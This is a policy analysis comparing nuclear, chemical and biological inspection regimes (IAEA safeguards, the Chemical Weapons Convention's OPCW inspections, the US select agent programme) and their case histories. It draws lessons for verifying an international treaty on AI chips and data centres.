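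On routine inspections, inspectors confirm the count, collect the camera records and test a sample of the items. Under the standard agreement, they give 24 hours' notice before visiting the most sensitive stores and a week's notice elsewhere. They can also make some visits without warning. The state can object to individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran excluded about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. An AI treaty should limit how many inspectors a country may reject, because few people have the necessary skills.

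Every year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each country as a whole. The strongest is that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. If the IAEA is less sure that the country has no secret material, it limits this conclusion to the material the government declared. According to an EU statement in June 2026, the IAEA had most recently drawn the stronger conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted its broadest inspection rules. Countries with the stronger conclusion generally get fewer routine inspections, which gives governments a reason to be open. An AI treaty could likewise offer fewer routine inspections to countries with a good record on data centres.

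### How the IAEA decides how often to visit

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on how much material would be dangerous and how quickly someone could turn it into a weapon. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The timeliness goal is the period within which inspectors should detect that this amount has gone missing.

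| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

Uranium-235 is the part of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Inspectors aim to detect a loss of separated plutonium quickly because skilled people could make it into bomb parts in a few weeks at most. They have longer for used fuel, which is so radioactive that extracting its plutonium takes more time. A used assembly from Bushehr contains roughly 4 kg of plutonium, so the loss of two would be significant. Inspectors aim to detect such a loss within three months, so they visit the plant about four times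 a year. In 2026 they visited on 1–3 June and 12–15 September.

Iran's most worrying material is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, gave the Associated Press a similar estimate of up to ten bombs (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026)). Inspectors should check such material every month.

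Critics have long thought the significant quantities are too high. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium, and a modern design could use less. Lowering the significant quantities would require more inspections, though, and the IAEA has kept them unchanged for decades.

The IAEA made more than 3,000 verification visits in 2024 to over 1,300 sites in 190 states, according to its summary of that year. Its safeguards department has fewer than a thousand staff, of whom roughly 280 are inspectors. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* gives a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026. A little over a third of this usually goes on safeguards, or about €125,000 per site. A large data centre costs far more than that, so the difficulty for an AI inspectorate would probably be finding qualified people rather than funding.

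### Iraq: the sites nobody declared

Iraq was under full safeguards in the 1980s. Inspectors went to its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the site and constructing larger plants elsewhere. In practice, inspectors went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material. They discovered the scale of the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider access. They also learned that Iraq had begun a crash effort in 1990 to make a bomb from declared reactor fuel, which twice-yearly visits might not have exposed in time.

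In 1992 the IAEA's governing board asked states to provide design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility. The previous rule, known as Code 3.1, had normally allowed them to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the standard safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it also has to declare uranium mines, factories for enrichment equipment, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can go to these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and take swabs to look for traces of uranium.

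The Additional Protocol is voluntary. By the end of 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements, so in the other 45 inspectors had only the narrower powers those agreements give them. Negotiators of an AI treaty would do better to include access to undeclared sites in the treaty itself, because a government with something to hide could decline a later supplement.

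### North Korea: accounts that did not match

North Korea let inspectors in for the first time in 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it extracted about 90 grams from damaged fuel. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the radioactive waste. One product of plutonium's decay builds up at a known rate, so chemists could estimate when North Korea had separated the plutonium. They found evidence that it had done so three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, which meant North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared.

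American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, a rarely used power that lets it go beyond declared sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board declared North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement without having seen the suspected waste.

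*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar rule for AI, under which refusing to cooperate could count as evidence of a violation or as a violation in itself. The IAEA's board could reach its finding over North Korea's objections, but the Executive Council in MIRI's draft could not reach one over the objections of the United States or China.

Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires 90 days' notice. North Korea suspended its withdrawal after 89 days to negotiate with the United States, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium production under IAEA supervision. In December 2002 it broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The next month it left the treaty, arguing that it had only one day of notice left. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

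The IAEA has made much more use of satellite images and environmental samples since then, but neither could keep North Korea in the treaty. A government willing to break seals would probably also ignore the duty in MIRI's draft to give up its chips when it leaves. Foreign inspectors can warn the other parties, who have to decide beforehand how they will respond.

### Iran: lost access after the bombing

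An opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran then applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily until 2006, and did so again under a 2015 deal with world powers. The deal limited enrichment and gave inspectors unusually close access, including to the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA put the cost of monitoring the deal and applying the Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year (IAEA (2025)). The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and the early-design rule. Since then, inspectors have not been able to count new centrifuges.

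Inspectors also found uranium particles at places that Iran had never declared. The IAEA concluded that three of these sites had belonged to an organised secret nuclear programme, which lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that day. Inspectors planned to visit it the next morning, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites before they could go. The United States joined nine days later. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

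The inspectors left in June 2025, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi told the board in November that they had returned to many of the undamaged sites after an agreement in September (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the agreement that month, when the board passed a resolution asking for more information about its uranium. Since a second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026, inspectors have been able to work only at Bushehr.

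The IAEA has not been able to verify Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. In November 2026 four Western governments told the IAEA's board that there was no technical obstacle to inspections and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Earlier that month Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it knows confidential.

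Iran has an obvious interest in delay, but its complaint would worry other countries too. A register of nuclear sites or data centres is also a list of targets. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes as a precedent for bombing data centres. The strikes wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. A government that bombed a data centre could likewise destroy many chips but lose track of the rest, along with any copies of the model stored elsewhere. An AI treaty that permits such attacks should at least set out how inspectors would regain access afterwards.

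Iran's case has not yet led to a reform like the Additional Protocol. It has shown that the IAEA can state publicly and precisely what the agency does not know, but cannot force a government to give its inspectors access.

### Where the comparison with AI chips works

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) finds the nuclear comparison appealing because AI training depends on hardware that inspectors can see and count. The supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield proposes using access to chips as the reward for joining an international AI agency.

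Chips also resemble fuel assemblies more than plutonium powder, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. The number at a site should therefore match the records exactly. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking what declared data centres do and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. Inspectors in Iraq did well at the nuclear equivalent of the first task but failed at the second.

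### Where it fails

Computation, unlike nuclear work, leaves no physical residue. Inspectors detected North Korea's activities from its waste two years later, and uranium particles revealed Iranian work that had ended well over a decade earlier. A chip used for a banned training run is physically the same as one used for weather forecasting. If the operator has deleted the model and the records, an inspector who arrives afterwards has nothing to sample. Gaps in monitoring are therefore more serious than at nuclear sites. After a camera fails at Bushehr, inspectors can recount the fuel, but they cannot go back and measure computation that went unmonitored.

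Chips can be switched to a different use within hours, whereas a state that wants a bomb from low-enriched reactor fuel needs months and special equipment to enrich it further. Tarn, the imaginary company with 4,000 H100s, could stop renting them out in the morning and start a banned run in the afternoon. It would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The IAEA's shortest timeliness goal, which applies to separated plutonium, is one month, so inspections on that schedule would leave time for about four such runs between visits. Inspectors would need equipment that monitors the chips continuously, or would have to be stationed at the site like the NRC's resident inspectors.

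Accounting for computation is also more like measuring nuclear material in powder form than counting fuel assemblies. A site with 700,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed performs about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If inspectors could account for all but 1% of this, the missing 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be nine times ControlAI's training threshold and ninety times MIRI's limit. A treaty could not rely on annual totals for a site of this size, even if inspectors could measure them to within 1%.

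Trained models, which a treaty would most need to contain, are easy to copy. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, and the chip register still balances. Nuclear inspectors can also treat a significant quantity as nearly constant, because it depends on physics. The equivalent figure for AI would need continual revision as training becomes more efficient.

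The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, keep their weapons and does not require them to accept safeguards. They have volunteered some civilian facilities, and the IAEA selects a few of these to inspect. Under an AI treaty, most inspections would have to take place in the United States and China, because they have most of the chips. Both countries would have to accept much more inspection than they have accepted from the IAEA.

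## Inspections of chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The United States and China already admit foreign inspectors to private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. All 193 members have the same duties, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats the five nuclear-weapon states differently. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Most of their routine visits are to companies that make products such as dyes, pesticides or medicines, because similar equipment and ingredients could produce weapons. Large data centres are also mostly private and have both harmless and dangerous uses, so the convention is a closer model for them than nuclear safeguards are.

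### Which plants a government must declare

Under the convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if somebody intends to use it to kill or injure people by poisoning them. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists because water companies widely use it, but the Syrian air force broke the treaty by dropping it on villages.

The lists, called schedules, determine which plants a government must report and how closely inspectors watch them. According to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the choice of schedule for each chemical depended on its toxicity, its history of use in war and its commercial value. Schedule 1 contains weapons with hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains mainly weapons ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A fourth class covers plants that make large amounts of most other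 organic (carbon-based) chemicals, since they could switch to making more dangerous ones. The quantities in the table are annual.

| Class | Examples | Declare above | Routine visits above | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Visits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g for most laboratories | 100 g | 24 hours | no fixed limit | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
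| Schedule 3 | phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | many solvents and plastics ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

A factory that uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year appears in its government's declaration but gets no routine inspections. An AI treaty could also set a lower threshold for declaration than for routine inspection. For example, governments would declare every cluster above 16 chips, while inspectors concentrated on sites large enough for a banned training run.

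The convention also requires something close to a facility licence. A government must approve each facility that makes more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year, and no country may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Australia's law (Australian Government, 2014) handles this approval through permits. It covers permit conditions, renewal, transfer, revocation and review of decisions, most of which ControlAI's briefs lack.

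### One factory's inspection

If the OPCW chooses to inspect a Texas factory that used 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year to make ink, it must tell the American government at least 48 hours before the inspectors reach the site. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also licenses chip exports, informs the company. Under *15 C.F.R. Part 716*, the Bureau leads, hosts and escorts the inspection. Some governments do more. Singapore Customs' *Notification Period* says that its officials go to the plant beforehand to help the operator prepare. Such visits are useful when everyone is honest, but dishonest officials could use one to help a data centre hide a violation.

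The inspection opens with a briefing of at most three hours, in which managers use maps and other documents to explain the site, its processes and its safety rules. A Schedule 2 factory normally also has a facility agreement, which the OPCW and the government negotiate after the first inspection. The company can help prepare it. The agreement settles in advance which areas inspectors may enter on later inspections, which records they may read, how they will take samples and how they will protect what they learn.

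The inspectors check whether the factory is making any Schedule 1 chemical, whether its declaration was accurate, and whether any thiodiglycol has gone elsewhere. They follow the chemical from the delivery area through the tanks and pipes to the outside of the reaction vessels, then on to the product store and the waste treatment. They also compare the records with one another. If the factory had 3 tonnes in stock in January, received 42 and had 5 left in December, it used 40 tonnes and should have made a corresponding amount of ink.

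Inspectors may also ask for samples. Factory staff usually take these while the inspectors watch, and the host country can keep duplicates. If possible, the inspectors analyse the samples on site with their own instruments. The host country can ask them to use a "blinded" mode, in which the software shows only whether a sample contains chemicals relevant to the convention. This lets inspectors rule out mustard gas at an ink factory, for example, without learning the ink's recipe.

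Inspectors have 96 hours to finish unless the government agrees to more time. Within a day of finishing, they give the government their preliminary findings in writing. The government receives their report within ten days and can attach comments, and the final version reaches the OPCW's director-general within 30 days of the inspection. The report is limited to facts, and the member states decide whether anyone has broken the treaty.

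### Two hundred visits a year

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. It has about 100 inspectors, who also deal with old and abandoned weapons and with special missions. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to routine inspection, so inspectors visited about 4% of them in 2025. That rate averages one visit per site every 25 years, though inspectors visit Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, which are much fewer, far more often.

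The OPCW chooses which Schedule 2 sites to inspect based on the danger of the chemicals and what the plant does with them. It picks Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants by a weighted random draw, which also spreads the inspections among countries. Each country's yearly inspections across these last two classes are capped at three plus 5% of its declared sites in those classes, or at 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites could have eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 could have 20. This cap would be a mistake in an AI treaty, because it would cut inspections most in the United States and China, which have most of the chips.

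Lack of money now constrains the OPCW's inspections more than any rule does. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. A month earlier, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) had warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. An AI inspectorate would probably also get most of its money from the United States and China, and either could weaken the inspection of its own data centres by paying late. Members could give the inspectorate some protection by paying a year's costs into a reserve before the treaty takes effect.

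### How companies keep their secrets

The convention has a separate annex on confidential information, which is as legally binding as the main text, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Inspectors may ask only for information they need to check compliance. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave, the organisation classifies documents by how much damage a leak would do, and a commission hears disputes about breaches. MIRI's draft offers developers much less protection, because the American and Chinese governments would receive everything companies submit.

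The host government can use managed access at the most sensitive places. It may remove papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of relevant chemicals. It can also let inspectors choose a set number of rooms at random instead of showing them every room. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to an area. If it withholds access, it must still make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in some other way.

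Some of these measures would work well at a data centre. An operator could cover the labels on a customer's racks, and inspectors could open a random sample of servers to count the chips. Logging off the computers would be self-defeating, because the inspectors are there to check them. The blinded instrument suggests a better approach, in which software would report only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a job exceeded the permitted FLOP. Chemists could build such an instrument because they had reference measurements for the chemicals they were looking for, but reliable software of this kind would be much harder to make.

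### How industry came to accept inspectors

Chemical companies helped to design the inspections. From 1988 more than a dozen governments held trial inspections at working plants and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. Britain also ran practice challenge inspections at sensitive government sites, including military ones, which helped to develop managed access. In 1989 industry representatives and officials met in Canberra, where the industry publicly supported a ban on chemical weapons. This support mattered. A later attempt to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons lacked comparable support and failed.

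American chemical companies also had commercial reasons to support the convention. It bans exports of Schedule 2 chemicals to countries that have not joined, so the companies stood to lose foreign sales if the United States stayed out. Their trade association lobbied for ratification, which the Senate approved by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before the convention took effect.

AI developers do not yet have the same interest. Inspections would not open any new market to them, and MIRI's draft would also require them to stop their most ambitious work. A treaty that barred members from selling chips or cloud services to non-members would give companies a reason to want their government to join. Trial inspections could start before such a treaty took effect and show whether managed access is adequate for model parameters and customer data.

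### What the United States changed

The United States needs domestic legislation to make companies admit inspectors under a treaty. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998, more than a year after the convention took effect, and inspections of commercial plants in the United States began only in 2000. The Act makes refusing a lawful inspection an offence. An owner can still withhold consent, and officials then need a warrant. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, but the Senate insisted on a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. The government alleging a violation might therefore have to show an American judge intelligence that it would prefer to keep secret.

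American law also limits inspectors' powers. It bars them from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad, although the convention lets the OPCW use laboratories it has approved in several countries. It also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. Companies wanted the ban on sending samples abroad to protect their formulas. An American laboratory may be competent, but a government that suspected the United States of cheating would have to trust a test done there, and every other country could claim the same privilege.

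Congress would probably want similar exceptions for data centres, such as a ban on taking logs out of the country and a presidential right to refuse inspections. Negotiators should agree in advance on what the host must offer instead. Inspectors could, for instance, examine the logs in a jointly guarded room on site. A presidential veto would be harder to accommodate, because Chinese leaders would certainly demand one too.

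### Challenge inspections

Routine visits go only to declared plants. For other places, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. It would go as follows:

1. The accusing state sends a request to the director-general and to the OPCW's Executive Council, naming the site and the rule it thinks the other state has broken.
2. The director-general informs the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
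3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.
4. The host takes the inspectors to the site, where they can watch the exits and search vehicles that leave. The two sides may argue about the exact boundary, but the host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours on the site, under managed access. The accusing state can send an observer if the host agrees.
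6. The final report is due within 30 days. The Council then considers whether the accused state has broken the convention, and whether the accuser abused its right. An abusive accuser may have to pay for the inspection.

The Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, 31 out of 41, vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. MIRI's draft reverses this rule, so no inspection happens until the Council agrees. The convention's rule is much better. It works more easily with 41 members than with two, which is a good reason to give other countries seats on an AI treaty's council.

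The timetable would have to be shorter for data centres, however. Under the Convention, the accused can have 120 hours between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Chemical residues may well survive that long, but a data centre operator could delete a model and its records within hours.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed this for 1997 to July 2025, and no request has become public since. The most obvious explanation is that a request is politically risky. The accuser has to formally accuse another government, may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and risks being challenged in return. If inspectors find nothing because the accused state moved the evidence, that state can say the inspection cleared it. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by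 Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, adds that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron.

Governments have also used gentler methods than challenge inspections. They have asked the OPCW for technical help after poisonings at home, as Britain did after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, and have set up special missions for Syria. The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, but many of its members have neglected to prepare for them. By May 2025, 51 had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies.

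The right to request a challenge inspection might deter cheating even if nobody uses it, but that effect is impossible to measure. After 29 years without a request, making the first would also be an extraordinary step, which makes states more reluctant to take it. An AI treaty could avoid this by giving each party a few short-notice visits a year that require no accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. Their proposal would also overcome a weakness of the OPCW, whose staff cannot open an investigation themselves. In March 2026 the director-general told the Council that this limit applied to alleged chemical attacks in Sudan.

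### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after sarin rockets killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to attack. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The disarmament was unusually fast. Ships took the most dangerous chemicals abroad in 2014, and the OPCW verified that all the declared chemicals and facilities were destroyed.

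Syria's declaration left a great deal out. OPCW specialists began questioning it in 2014 and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. Meanwhile, President Bashar al-Assad's forces continued to use chemical weapons. AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020) reports that OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for sarin and chlorine attacks on the village of Lataminah in March 2017.

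*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded a challenge inspection instead of bombing Syria in April 2018. An inspection would have been more clearly lawful and would have tested the procedure, but it probably would not have revealed much. Inspectors would have depended on the Syrian government for access and safety, as did the OPCW investigators already in Damascus that month, who waited a week to reach Douma, the site of the latest attack. Governments also had a less confrontational option, because a special decision of 2013 had given the OPCW the right to visit undeclared Syrian sites that another member identified.

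The OPCW's members could at least act without Syria's consent. In 2018 they voted to let investigators name those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia opposed both measures but had no veto. Neither measure made Assad disclose the rest of his programme. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) describes the Assad government's conduct as 12 years of "obstruction and deception".

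Access improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government invited the inspectors back, handed over tens of thousands of documents and let them interview scientists from the old programme. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Assad's government had declared (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026), and by September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

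Syria's government lost evidence even though it was cooperating. In August 2025 former officials told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the government to leave them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them in December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that might have come from the cylinders, but could not confirm it. MIRI's rule that officials must watch every broken chip being destroyed would prevent similar uncertainty about what happened to the chips.

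In Syria, as in Iraq, inspectors checked what the government had declared while it kept other weapons hidden. But in Syria they noticed the gaps early by comparing the declaration with samples, documents and interviews. Data centre inspectors would have no samples, so a treaty should require operators to keep purchase records, electricity bills and computing logs for many years, and give inspectors the right to interview engineers.

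### What would work at a data centre

Facility agreements would transfer to data centres almost unchanged. Every large data centre has a different layout and different customers, and inspectors who arrive to check a week-long training run cannot spend the first two days negotiating. Time limits, national escorts and fixed dates for reports would also transfer, but the method of selecting sites would not. If inspectors made 200 visits a year to the 775 foreign data centre projects that Richardson and colleagues counted, they would reach each one about once every four years, and no visits would be left for American sites. In that time Tarn, the imaginary company with 4,000 H100s, could complete about 200 training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

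The OPCW can manage with rare visits partly because making chemical weapons is hard to hide. A company that wanted to make nerve gas in a pesticide plant would need particular ingredients and protection for its workers, and it would struggle to clean every trace from its pipes in 48 hours. The inspectors' task is also relatively well defined, since a laboratory can establish whether a sample contains sarin. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is much more a matter of opinion. A treaty that limits FLOP and chips would spare them most of those judgements.

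Lists updated as slowly as the convention's schedules would also fall behind AI. The text of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records a change to Schedule 1 that took effect in June 2020. It added the Novichok family of nerve agents, one of which had been used in Salisbury 27 months earlier. At the recent pace, the computation used in the largest training runs would grow more than twentyfold in that time. The convention guards against this delay by defining chemical weapons by their purpose, so Novichoks were illegal as weapons before they were listed. An AI treaty could likewise prohibit any attempt to build superintelligence, however much computation it involved, and use numerical thresholds only to decide who must report and admit inspectors.

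An AI inspectorate would be harder to staff than a chemical one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW makes most staff leave after seven years, and has lost so much experience as a result that in 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors. An AI inspectorate could borrow engineers from companies for a year or two, but they would be inspecting their employers' competitors. It would do better to pay more, hire permanent staff and bar them, for some time after they leave, from joining any company they had inspected.

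## Licences for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

An American laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus or anthrax bacteria needs a federal licence. The FBI vets its staff, and government inspectors visit a little less than once a year on average. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons worldwide, does not provide for inspections. Foreign inspectors therefore have no right to visit, and other governments have to rely largely on what the United States tells them.

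### How a laboratory gets and keeps its licence

The US Congress created the Federal Select Agent Program in 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and greatly extended it in 2002, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people. The programme regulates who may hold, use or transfer select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. At the end of 2024 the programme's list had nearly 70 entries, including smallpox, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, oversees the agents that threaten people, and an agency of the Agriculture Department oversees those that threaten animals and plants.

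Officials call this licence a certificate of registration. The applicant names the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the rooms and the planned work. It also writes security and safety plans and appoints an official responsible for compliance. Inspectors visit before the programme issues the certificate, which lasts up to three years.

A registered laboratory must apply for an amendment if it wants to add a room, an agent or a new line of research. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 960 approved amendments at 230 registered laboratories. Data centres would probably need amendments at least as often, because their chips and customers change often. New applicants can wait years for approval. One of the seven that the programme approved in 2024 had applied in 2019.

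The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access to the pathogens and repeats the check every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The FBI rejected 18 people that year, mostly for criminal convictions or for being in the country illegally. But a records check reveals little about someone with a clean record. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist whose job was to work with anthrax. A data centre would have the same difficulty with an engineer who decided to steal a model.

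Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval for some experiments, such as making a listed agent resistant to an important drug or giving the virus that causes Covid-19 the genes that make the SARS virus dangerous. The programme received only two such requests in 2024, both for work on botulinum toxin, and approved them. A data centre licence could similarly allow ordinary computing jobs and require separate permission for a few named kinds of training.

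### Inspections and penalties

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. One or two inspectors can check a simple laboratory in a day, while a large one may take ten people a couple of weeks. Inspectors can come without notice. The programme grades violations as low, moderate or serious, as its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* explains. In 2025 it issued 164 inspection reports and found only two violations that needed urgent action, according to its summary from June 2026.

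A laboratory with serious problems can agree to a corrective plan, which officials then monitor closely. If it declines, it has 30 days to fix the problems or risk losing its registration. Officials can suspend the whole registration or just the part that covers the unsafe work, though they did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. Partial suspension would also be useful at a data centre with many customers.

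Laboratories reported nine losses and 273 releases that year. Most of the losses were record-keeping errors, and releases include spills and needle injuries that may have exposed a worker. Nobody fell ill. Since the programme took its present form in 2003, no laboratory worker has died from this work and no illness has been reported among the public, a good record that is partly due to luck.

### Live anthrax sent out as dead

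In June 2014, scientists at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid so that colleagues could safely use the remains to test an instrument. They checked for growth after 24 hours, saw none, and sent the samples to laboratories with fewer precautions. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on the plates left behind. The mistake may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, but none became ill.

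The Defense Department did not respond by telling its own laboratories to check their methods. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live anthrax spores in an army shipment of supposedly dead ones, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). The spores came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which supplied dead anthrax for developing detection equipment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, put the total at 575 live shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015.

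The military laboratory at Dugway used radiation to kill its anthrax spores. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), the record of a July 2015 hearing, reports that Dugway had been treating more spores at once than experiments showed the radiation could reliably kill, and that its tests then missed the survivors. The military's other anthrax laboratories had also gone beyond the experimental evidence. Four laboratories were using four different methods, under four chains of command that did not communicate with one another.

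An earlier warning came in 2007, when a research facility found live anthrax in a shipment that Dugway had certified as dead. Dugway's own test had detected the live bacteria, but Dugway had ignored the result. The health department's inspector general can fine violators, but sent Dugway a letter telling it to examine its practices, then a second letter after Dugway sent out botulinum toxin without authorisation. By July 2015 the inspector general had imposed 20 fines worth $2.4 million, but none on a federal laboratory, because the money would only have moved from one part of the government to another. A fine on a military data centre would also only move money within the government, so a regulator would need the power to suspend the centre's work.

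The CDC suspended Dugway's registration in August 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Army report*.

### What the inspectors had checked

Federal inspectors and military officials had missed Dugway's failures for more than a decade, according to Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016). GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit of the whole programme, helps to explain how. Inspectors used checklists covering buildings, security, training, records and safety plans. They checked vial counts against the inventory and spent time confirming that "Rob" in one record and "Robert" in another were the same person. They did not verify that a laboratory's procedures worked, because the programme considered this the laboratory's own responsibility.

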